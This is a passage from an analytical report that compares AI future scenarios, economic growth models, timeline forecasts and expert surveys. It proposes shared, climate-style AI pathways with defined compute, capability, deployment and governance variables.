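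The team then checked every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that were implausible or contradictory, a technique called morphological analysis. Five factors with two outcomes each give only 40 pairs of outcomes to check, and ruling out one pair removes all eight combinations that contain it. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

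This is a sensible way to choose material for a workshop, but it doesn't produce a representative sample of plausible futures. GO-Science also deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to manage the risks. A safety policy tested only in troubled scenarios will tend to look more useful than it would in a calmer one.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates the set. It treats job losses and AI use as separate factors, which makes six factors and 64 possible combinations. The team kept many of the earlier themes, merged two of the old scenarios and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. In the foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, says she wants departments to use the set as "a shared baseline".

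| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores run from 1 to 5 and are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030 when the team wrote them, so scores from the two editions can't be compared. Open Frontier scores 1 for capability and its 2023 predecessor scored 3, even though AI improved enormously in between. A 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The new edition also gives Slow Burn two different scores for access, 3 in the main text and 2 in the annex that explains the changes. This hardly matters in a workshop, but two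 modellers could enter different numbers for the same scenario.

### Yearly numbers from a think tank

According to the Centre for Future Generations, its researchers built their scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. They began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers discarded the sets that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into five scenarios, each with two endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents each scenario as a story with dated events.

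Leaving a future out of a baseline because it seems less relevant is risky. The researchers left out worlds with powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) but no large-scale misuse. They did so "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse seemed more useful for policymakers to think about. Anyone who used the set to weigh the benefits of open models against the risks would therefore start with a bias toward the risks.

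The most useful feature for modellers is a yearly estimate of the largest amount of training compute used in a single run. The starting point is 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Each scenario has its own growth factor, which shrinks every year as electricity, chips and data become harder to get. On the simplest reading, the compute after $n$ years is

$$C_n = C_0 \, g^n d^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

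where $C_0$ is the starting point, $g$ is the first year's growth factor and $d$ is the fraction of that factor that remains each year. For the slowest scenario, The Plateau, $g$ is 2.5 and $d$ is 0.7, so compute grows about 5-fold in three years. For Take-off the values are 3.5 and 0.9, and compute grows about 31-fold. The researchers then adjust these figures for events in the stories, such as an invasion of Taiwan.

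They also give yearly scores for how well AI can automate AI research, based on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks from METR. A score of 1 matches a strong reference solution, and the best score in 2024 was 0.75. They expect the test to stop being informative before scores reach about 1.7, so it is a poor guide to the fastest scenarios, in which AI does all the research. They describe the numbers as illustrations of the stories and recommend comparing trends across scenarios rather than relying on any single value.

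### What a modeller would get from each set

| | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | GO-Science (UK, 2026) | Centre for Future Generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Words only, as one cause of faster or slower progress | Words only, as part of the capability score | Yearly numbers for the largest training run |
| Capabilities | Nine scores for 2030, and task lengths for seven kinds of work | One score for 2030, with a detailed description | Yearly scores for automating AI research, and dated stories |
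| Deployment | A few words, mainly on how much human help AI needs | Scores for adoption and labour displacement, with descriptions | Words in the dated stories |
| Governance | Mostly open, with policy as one possible cause of each scenario | A score for global cooperation, with UK policy left out | Yes or no for an international agreement, and laws in the stories |

An economist could take capabilities from the OECD, adoption from the UK and compute from the Centre for Future Generations, but the combination wouldn't necessarily be consistent. For example, Progress Slows and Slow Burn, despite sounding alike, draw on evidence from about half a year apart and make different assumptions about how people would use AI. None of the three sets gives yearly numbers for deployment, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. Two economists could both use Augmented Growth and still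 choose quite different adoption rates, because a score of 4 doesn't translate into a percentage.

Each set has something the others lack. The OECD's nine scales can describe uneven progress much better than one overall score. GO-Science summarises its five scenarios as three capability trajectories and suggests using these on their own to write scenarios for particular policy areas. A researcher could then keep a trajectory fixed while changing assumptions about adoption or regulation, which is the closest the UK set comes to the climate framework's separate parts.

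### Other governments' choices are part of the UK baseline

GO-Science left UK government policy out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own ideas against them. It called this "policy off" in the 2023 edition, and conceded that a UK government that did nothing until 2030 would be implausible. The designers of the SSPs accepted a similar implausibility when they left out climate policy.

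However, the SSPs leave out new climate policy everywhere, while GO-Science removed only one country's AI policy. In its Take-Off scenario, the US government and leading American companies share control of the most advanced AI, and China has nationalised its AI sector. In Slow Burn, governments use trade controls to limit access to important AI inputs, and in Open Frontier, export controls restrict the supply of computing power.

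For a British civil servant this is mostly reasonable, since the UK can't set American export rules. But it makes the set much less useful to someone in Washington, or to a researcher anywhere who studies international agreements. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes countries have already agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the UK, so the baseline seems to include at least one British policy by mistake.

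Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but Transformation Economy has little cooperation and scores 4 on security, while Augmented Growth scores 5. The two scenarios also differ in who controls AI, how widely people use it and how many jobs it replaces, so nobody could attribute the difference in security to those standards. A scenario matrix like the one for climate would include the same world with and without the standards.

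The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have the same problem more visibly, because one of their nine questions is about an international agreement. The stories also include national laws. In one ending of The Plateau, American, European and Chinese lawmakers ban the publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

### What the sets owe to the SSPs and to each other

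The Centre for Future Generations names the SSPs as one of its influences. Its researchers admired how the SSPs combine stories with modelled baselines, and took from them the idea that AI futures should include factors such as inequality and government capacity. They don't propose an AI equivalent of the SSPs, though, and say their method may not suit other studies.

The SSP designers began with two outcomes, the challenges to mitigation and to adaptation, and worked back from them. The Centre also seems to have misunderstood this, since it writes that the designers started as it did, by listing the main drivers of change. Its reference for this step is a chapter from 2001, about a decade before the SSPs. The Centre, the OECD and GO-Science all begin with causes, so their methods are closer to that of the older climate scenarios. Their scenarios therefore don't systematically cover the range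 of how hard it would be to make AI safe. In three of the five UK scenarios, for instance, security scores 4 or 5.

Other groups had been writing AI scenarios for years. The Centre drew on a story that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, and consulted the group behind a later one, AI 2027. Each follows a single main timeline in great detail, which helps researchers check whether a chain of events makes sense but is less useful for comparing policies across different futures. Convergence Analysis founded the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group in which researchers criticise each other's drafts. According to the Centre, the network exists to share ideas, which is much less than agreeing on common inputs.

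The sets have separate publishers but are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also contributed to the Centre's project and is among the experts GO-Science thanks for reviews or advice. Some descriptions are also very similar. In both Progress Continues and the UK's middle trajectory, AI makes up for its limited ability to learn on the job by using stored facts and regular automated retraining. Any agreement among the three sets about what AI might look like in 2030 is partly due to some of the same people having worked on them.

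The same caution applies to their best-known use. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the OECD scenarios in its discussion of AI's future. Hobbs and colleagues thank that report's writing team for its input, and Bengio was one of the nine experts they interviewed. The report gave the scenarios a large audience, but its use of them isn't evidence that researchers unconnected to the project found them useful.

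A British health project is a better example of what happens when someone else adopts a set. The Department of Health and Social Care tested its plans against three of the five UK scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off). It dropped the two slow scenarios because it wanted to assume that advanced AI would exist and ask how the health system should respond. It also redefined the factors, for example by expanding "global cooperation" to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad.

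GO-Science encourages this kind of adaptation and presents the project as a model for other departments. But the department can no longer say how its plans would fare if AI progress slowed, and another department that used the original definitions would get results that look comparable but aren't. Researchers who adapted the SSPs to particular regions had the same problem. GO-Science says departments have widely used the 2023 edition, but doesn't say how many did or what they changed.

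### The slowest scenarios against AI in December 2026

A low scenario for AI can go out of date because, once companies have built AI that can do something, they are unlikely to lose the ability by 2030 unless a government forces them to give it up. Emissions, by contrast, can fall again after exceeding a pathway. If today's AI is already better at something than a scenario's AI of 2030, that scenario is probably no longer possible, at least for that ability.

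The OECD's task lengths allow the most exact test. A time horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time. For software, the OECD started from the longest time horizon in the data, 137 minutes, and used a doubling time of seven months. The last column below extends the OECD's rules from October 2025 to November 2026.

| Scenario | Rule | Task length in mid-2030 | The same in hours | Implied for November 2026 |
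| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 4 | 4 to 5 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 48 | 6 to 7 hours |
| Progress Continues | One doubling every seven months | 24 days | 576 | About 8 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | Over 730 | 9 to 10 hours |

In METR's latest results, AI can finish tasks about 40 hours long, or a working week, and Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models that can do them. That is ten times the 2030 figure for Progress Stalls. The best model had already passed that 2030 figure by mid-January 2026, a few weeks before the OECD paper came out, when it reached about five hours. The latest figure is close to the 2030 level in Progress Slows and about four times what even Progress Accelerates implies for this date.

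If the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months continued, AI would reach the Progress Continues scenario's 2030 figure in early 2028. Trends like this can change. The numbers are also not strictly comparable, because METR has replaced the version of the measure that the OECD used with one based on more tasks, and the latest results include even longer tasks. But these differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

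The OECD's "days" can also mislead. Hobbs and colleagues treat a month as 43,830 minutes, so each of their days is 24 hours of work. A "24-day" task would take someone working 40 hours a week more than 14 weeks. But the description of the same scenario mentions tasks that take a person roughly a month, which most readers would take to mean about 160 hours. A modeller who relied on the description could enter less than a third of the figure in the projections.

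Task length doesn't measure the quality of ideas, which the UK's slow scenario appears to have underestimated. In Slow Burn, the AI of 2030 is better than experts at software and cybersecurity but still "limited at producing novel insights". AI outperforms experts in mathematics only in the faster trajectories. GO-Science published the scenario in June 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. This conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers had been open since 1859 and was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

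Results on mathematics tests had improved just as sharply. In 2025, according to Hobbs and colleagues, the best AI systems could solve 20% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test written by mathematicians. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of that test and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. At least in mathematics, AI in December 2026 is beyond what Slow Burn describes for 2030.

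An original idea in mathematics may not mean that AI will have good ideas about medicine or foreign policy, because a computer can check a proof, and AI learns fastest where answers are easy to check. That is a fair defense of Slow Burn, but the scenario doesn't make an exception for mathematics. Its other limits on AI look more durable. The AI of 2030 in the scenario still needs people to step in now and then, and is worse than skilled people at strategy and negotiation.

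There is evidence for limits of this kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that needs judgment. The leading models also have different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

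AI in late 2026 is past the slow trajectory in mathematics but still resembles it in much office work. GO-Science's single capability score cannot represent this unevenness. The OECD's nine scales do better, and one variant of Progress Stalls already describes AI that is strong in mathematics and coding but weak elsewhere. But even in that variant, problem solving scores only 3 out of 5.

The Plateau is the easiest scenario to check because Özcan and colleagues attached dates to events. In their story, companies find it harder to raise money for huge data centres in late 2025, and by late 2026 progress has "further plateaued" because both data and investment are running short. GO-Science reports that outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025. For late 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. The scenario was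 more accurate about some details, such as accountants and programmers relying on specialised AI agents, but its main idea was wrong for 2026. AI could still reach a plateau later, at a much higher level than in the story.

The faster scenarios are harder to judge because most of what they describe lies ahead, and even "continued" progress depends on which trend continues. GO-Science says that the length of software tasks AI can complete rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling about every three months, but an annex to the same document gives a doubling time of seven months. Starting from 12 hours, tasks would reach about 2,000 hours by mid-2030 at the slower rate, roughly a year's work for one person, and more than a million hours at the faster one. GO-Science warns that its trajectories don't simply extend any single measure, but two teams that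 both assumed progress would continue at its current pace could still be describing very different levels of AI capability.

Updating a set can fix many of these problems, and GO-Science has updated its set once. The lowest scenario in the 2023 edition was AI Disappoints. By 2026 the team thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, so it rewrote the scenario as Slow Burn and made its AI more capable. The update came about two and a half years after the original, and AI's results in mathematics overtook part of the new version in about five months.

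## How AI forecasts and economic models differ in their assumed futures

Economists' estimates of how much AI will add to growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares two well-known examples. Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years. Anton Korinek's scenarios include GDP growth of up to 18% a year, which would make the economy about five times as large in a decade.

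Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues note that optimists and sceptics like these partly agree about the economic theory but assume very different AI capabilities and rates of adoption. Growth figures can also be in different units. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a forecast of 30% growth a year alongside a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7%, but the 7% is a total over ten years, or about 0.7% a year.

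Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) complain in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that differing frameworks make projections "hard to compare". How much a common baseline would help depends on whether the projections differ because of their inputs or because of the models.

### From investment to output in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is the model of AI closest in design to the integrated assessment models used in climate research. It has three parts, and the results of each feed into the next.

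The first part turns investment into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. In simplified form,

$$E = I \times H \times S$$

where $I$ is spending on computing, $H$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $S$ is how much more the software gets out of each operation than it did at the start. If spending doubled, chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective and software became 3 times as efficient, effective compute would rise 8.4-fold. Research spending improves both chips and software. Building data centres and chip factories too quickly raises their cost, and users can set a physical limit on how efficient chips become.

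The second part estimates automation from compute. Training compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many "digital workers" are available for those tasks. Users set the amount of effective compute needed to automate all tasks.

The third part calculates total output from human and digital work, buildings, machines and, optionally, a fixed resource such as land. People consume some of this output and invest the rest, partly in AI, so growth pays for more compute, which produces further growth.

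In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize consumption over time. Real companies have less reason to invest in research, because competitors share the benefits, and they don't know how much compute they would need to automate work. Two optional add-ons represent these problems, and Epoch AI expects both to reduce investment and slow automation.

Assumptions about how tasks fit together can matter as much as the amount of automation. If a business needs both software and deliveries, unlimited software won't help much when it is short of drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is low when tasks depend heavily on each other. Suppose AI can do a share $a$ of all tasks in unlimited amounts and people do the rest. Leaving out capital, and for $\sigma$ below 1, output is multiplied by

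$$(1-a)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

if displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, and by

$$(1-a)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

if they all stop working. GATE lets users choose between the same two extremes for displaced workers. With half of all tasks automated, the formulas give:

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stop working | Output if they move to other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
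| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 32 times |

This is a limiting case, and real effects over a few years would be much smaller, but the AI and the share of tasks it does are the same in every cell. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5 and report that published estimates range from below one to above one. Two teams could so make the same assumptions about automation and still produce output estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

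GATE's reference world is also unusual because it leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, whereas Korinek and colleagues compare their scenarios with an economy that keeps improving without AI. AI's effect on GDP would therefore have a different baseline in each model, even if both used the same figures for AI.

### A forecast of automated coding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts change quickly. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

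The original model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. That estimate depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this one parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33, but its 2032 date is for automating nearly all AI research, so it isn't directly comparable with a date for automated coding.

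In its next update, the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming, and a simplified version fits in one line:

$$t = d \log_2\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

Here $U_0$ is today's speedup, $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the speedup at which the milestone arrives, and $d$ is how long the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo's median values are a speedup of 2 today, a speedup of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months, which together give about 21 months.

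The largest uncertainty is the size of today's speedup. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, while Kokotajlo takes 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. The formula gives about 13 months with a speedup of 4 and 44 months with 1.04. Raising the speedup needed at the milestone from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Sharing an estimate of today's speedup would therefore do more to align such forecasts than agreeing on the speedup needed at the milestone. Researchers could improve that estimate by measuring today's speedup.

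All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The update also describes a comparability problem within the team. The team's published material implied that the forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI, but the forecasters had hardly discussed this, and some had assumed no such slowdown. They have now agreed to forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This very small shared baseline took a discussion and a paragraph of text, and readers can now rule out one reason for the forecasters' different dates.

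### Projections for jobs and the climate

Korinek and colleagues start much further along the chain, with AI already in use. Their paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though they write that the views are their own. A scenario in their model has five paths to 2030: how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, how much each use raises productivity, how often AI replaces people instead of helping them, and how many new tasks appear for people. Two more settings describe how hard it is for displaced workers to find other jobs.

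By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. All three scenarios use the same equations, so this twentyfold range comes from the inputs. Those inputs include much more than what AI can do, such as the productivity gain from each use of AI, which is one of the main things economists disagree about.

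The model also leaves out some of the ways in which AI could speed up its own development, so it can't produce explosive growth driven by research. In GATE, economic growth increases AI investment, which in turn increases growth. Running both models on the same inputs until 2030 could show how much that feedback matters.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a small and widely used model of the economy and the climate, and considers two futures. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows by about 2.1% a year in the second half of the century. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1% a year in 2100. The corresponding figure without AI is 1.8%. With little climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the slower case and 0.8°C in the faster one.

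The cost of that warming depends heavily on the assumed climate policy. In the industrial-revolution case, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic gains if governments do little to cut emissions, but only about 1% if they impose the best possible carbon tax. Both figures come from the same model with the same AI, but a reader who saw only one of them could reasonably conclude that AI is bad for the climate or that the problem is minor, depending on the figure. A study like this therefore needs a shared assumption about climate policy as well as one about AI.

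The table sets out what each model assumes about the future.

| | GATE | AI Futures Project | Korinek and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth | Calculated from investment | Trends as an input, with software progress calculated | Not included | Not included; AI is a type of capital |
| Capabilities | Share of tasks AI can do, calculated from compute | Dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder | Number of tasks affected and gain per task, as inputs | Two cases for economic growth |
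| Adoption | Calculated from the compute available to run AI | Mainly use inside AI companies | An input for each year | Calculated from investment in AI |
| Policy | An ideal planner, with policies for users to add | Nothing slows AI down | Politics left out | Several climate policies, none for AI |

Giving all four teams the same training compute figures would accomplish little, because only the AI Futures Project takes compute trends as an input. GATE calculates compute, so imposing a fixed path would switch off the investment decisions it was built to study, much as a fixed solar price does in some energy models. The other two have no input for compute. The share of tasks that AI can do would be a better common variable, because GATE produces it and Korinek and colleagues need something like it. However, GATE covers all work, while Korinek and colleagues cover only cognitive tasks.

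Some scenarios have no variable that other researchers could match in their own work. *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Costa and Aparicio, 2025) describes AI with a single variable, "AI and Digital Education Level", which ranges from 0 to 1. Another researcher couldn't tell what AI can do at 0.8 or how many people use it.

### Expert panels with shared scenarios

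Surveys can come closer to a test, because organisers can give everyone the same scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. It uses three scenarios for AI in 2030, and Karger and colleagues put almost the same ones to their economists:

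- In slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In rapid progress, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

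An early LEAP result shows how much the wording of a question matters. The organisers reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that rapid progress best matched events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would call it rapid. A later summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) uses the corrected wording, reporting that experts expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow.

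Karger and colleagues collected probabilities from a final sample of 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records (superforecasters) and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers. In February 2026, 231 experts from LEAP also answered a shorter version.

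If experts' growth forecasts differ mainly because their views of AI differ, the forecasts should be closer together when all the experts assume the same scenario. The table shows the range covered by the middle half of experts' best guesses for annual US growth from 2025 to 2029.

| Assumed AI progress | Economists in the main survey | Experts in LEAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each expert's own view | 2.0% to 3.0% | 2.2% to 3.1% |
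| Slow | 1.5% to 2.2% | 1.9% to 2.8% |
| Moderate | 2.2% to 3.0% | 2.5% to 4.0% |
| Rapid | 2.9% to 4.5% | 3.0% to 6.0% |

The economists' range shrank by 30% under slow progress and 20% under moderate progress, but widened by 60% under rapid progress. The LEAP experts' range didn't shrink under any scenario, and it more than tripled under rapid progress. Experts have thought much less about a world with such capable AI and have few historical examples to go by, so a common scenario did least to bring their forecasts together in the future that matters most for AI risk. It still revealed a disagreement that wasn't visible in their ordinary forecasts.

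Individual uncertainty followed the same pattern. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges of possible growth, the standard deviation was 1.49 percentage points when no scenario was specified, 1.36 under slow or moderate progress, and 1.98 under rapid progress.

Other forecasts depend more on the scenario. The economists expected AI to use 2.3% of US electricity in 2030 under slow progress, 4.9% under moderate progress and 7.4% under rapid progress, so a power company would benefit greatly from knowing which future a forecast assumes. When no scenario was specified, the economists' median forecast was 4.0%, whereas Wladawsky-Berger reports a LEAP forecast of 7%. The LEAP experts may have expected faster progress, or more electricity use at the same level of progress, but the headline figures can't show which.

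A capability scenario also doesn't specify how much people will use AI. Under a rapid-progress scenario, specialists in AI companies and AI policy expected people to use generative AI in 60% of working hours in 2050, while superforecasters expected 33%. Anyone who used this scenario as a baseline for job losses would still have to choose between those figures.

Other exercises with shared scenarios have been smaller. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and invited about 20 people to a workshop. Metaculus and FLI report that only five or six invitees answered a typical question. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier pilot with 18 participants on what would follow from much faster AI research. Groups this small can find good questions but can't reliably measure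 whether a common scenario reduces disagreement.

Panel forecasts also go out of date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven problems, was recently proved. The forecast had correctly rated such an event more likely than not, but a baseline that put it in the 2030s would have failed within about a year. The panel has begun to repeat questions, which should show how fast opinions change (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026).

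### What the dates refer to

Forecasts of when AI will arrive often describe different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Ege Erdil, the first author of GATE, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation the same month, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

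One person could believe both dates, even though they are more than a decade apart. Minimal AGI is a low threshold for what AI can do. Full automation also requires robots, factories to build them, and employers who use them. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages. Legg's forecast is about capability, while Erdil's also depends on the two later stages.

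Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. This is closer to Legg's subject, but it requires more capable AI and counts only AI produced by an intelligence explosion. The two researchers probably do disagree about how soon AI will be very capable, but the gap between their dates doesn't measure how much.

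Vague definitions make even a single prediction hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at about 6%, but its author first had to write a definition precise enough to test. Someone with a looser definition could expect the same events and give a much higher figure.

A common list of milestones would remove this kind of confusion. It could include automated coding, AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, and the automation of most jobs, each with a test for when it has happened. Forecasters could then give a date for each milestone without having to agree on what "AGI" means.

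### How much disagreement would remain

Leaving aside each forecaster's own uncertainty, views about AI progress accounted for only about 2% of the surveyed economists' disagreement about US growth to 2030, and even less of their disagreement about labour force participation in 2050.

That 2% partly reflects how much these economists expect AI to affect growth. It depends on how much they disagree about the chance of rapid progress, multiplied by the square of the change in growth they expect from it. On average they expected a change of about one percentage point. If they had expected ten, the same disagreement about AI progress would have counted a hundred times as much. It would then have been about twice as large as the disagreement within scenarios, assuming that stayed the same. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year when they pooled the forecasts, which limits the influence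 of anyone who expected explosive growth. Among people who think AI could transform the economy, the timing of capabilities probably accounts for much more of the disagreement.

Some evidence suggests that the remaining disagreement is largely about adoption. The survey's rapid scenario describes more capable AI than the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which leaves out advances in robotics. Yet the economists' median forecasts imply that GDP in 2030 would be only about 6.5% higher under rapid progress than under slow, compared with a gain of 32% in the extreme scenario. The economists expected people to use generative AI in about 24% of working hours by 2030, while in the extreme scenario AI does almost half of all cognitive work. These measures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that including adoption figures in a baseline would resolve part of the disagreement.

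Even with common figures, researchers would still disagree about how easily other tasks can make up for the ones AI can't do, where displaced workers go, and whether AI speeds up the research that improves it. In the simplified calculation above, changing only the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.8 raised output from 2.4 to 32 times its starting level.

A direct test would be fairly easy. GATE and the model by Korinek and colleagues both have interactive versions online, and Epoch AI designed GATE's parts so that other researchers could use them separately. A researcher could enter the cognitive part of GATE's automation path into the other model and compare the two models' GDP in 2030 before and after the change. Any remaining gap would come from differences in the economics, including assumptions about adoption.

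## What AI pathways would have to specify and whether the climate design transfers

The set sketched here is only an illustration to test whether the climate design would work for AI. It combines three speeds of AI progress with two speeds of adoption, giving six worlds with the same laws. Researchers could add a policy to any of the six, much as climate researchers do in the scenario matrix.

| Part | Variable | Unit | Time step |
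| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Largest training run | Operations | Year |
| Compute | Computing power available to run AI | Operations a second | Year |
| Capabilities | Time horizon at 50% and 80% success, on a named version of the test | Hours of skilled human work | Quarter |
| Capabilities | Time horizon on companies' everyday work | Hours of skilled human work | Quarter |
| Capabilities | Speed of AI research compared with 2025 | Multiple | Half-year |
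| Deployment | Working hours in which people use AI | % | Year |
| Deployment | AI actions that nobody approves beforehand | % | Year |
| Governance | Laws in force, whom they cover and when they start | Dated list | Each change |

Integrated assessment models usually move in steps of five or ten years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so even yearly figures would be too coarse for studying how a regulator reacts. Chip supply and working habits change more slowly.

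The table has two kinds of time horizon because AI does much better on tests than in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons implied by benchmark scores with the figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the companies' figures as about 16 and 9 minutes, so the benchmarks implied roughly nine and six hours. An economist studying programmers' jobs probably needs the companies' figures. The benchmark figures may suit a study of cyberattacks, where an AI system can easily check whether it has succeeded.

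The set could take its adoption figures from the economists' median forecasts for 2030, which are about 8% of working hours in the slow case and 24% in the fast one. The share of actions that AI systems take without human approval would need a new estimate.

### One family of pathways to 2030

Each capability pathway needs a starting value and a doubling time:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Here $H_0$ is the time horizon at the start, $t$ is months since then and $d$ is the doubling time in months. One possible starting value is the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Another is the latest figure, about 40 hours, for models including GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reviewed on 3 September. The table shows the time horizon each starting value gives for December 2030.

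| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 | Second figure in years of full-time work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 340 hours | 760 hours | 0.4 |
| 7 months | 3,700 hours | 6,200 hours | 3 |
| 4 months | 280,000 hours | 280,000 hours | 140 |
| 3.6 months (recent rate) | 850,000 hours | 740,000 hours | 370 |

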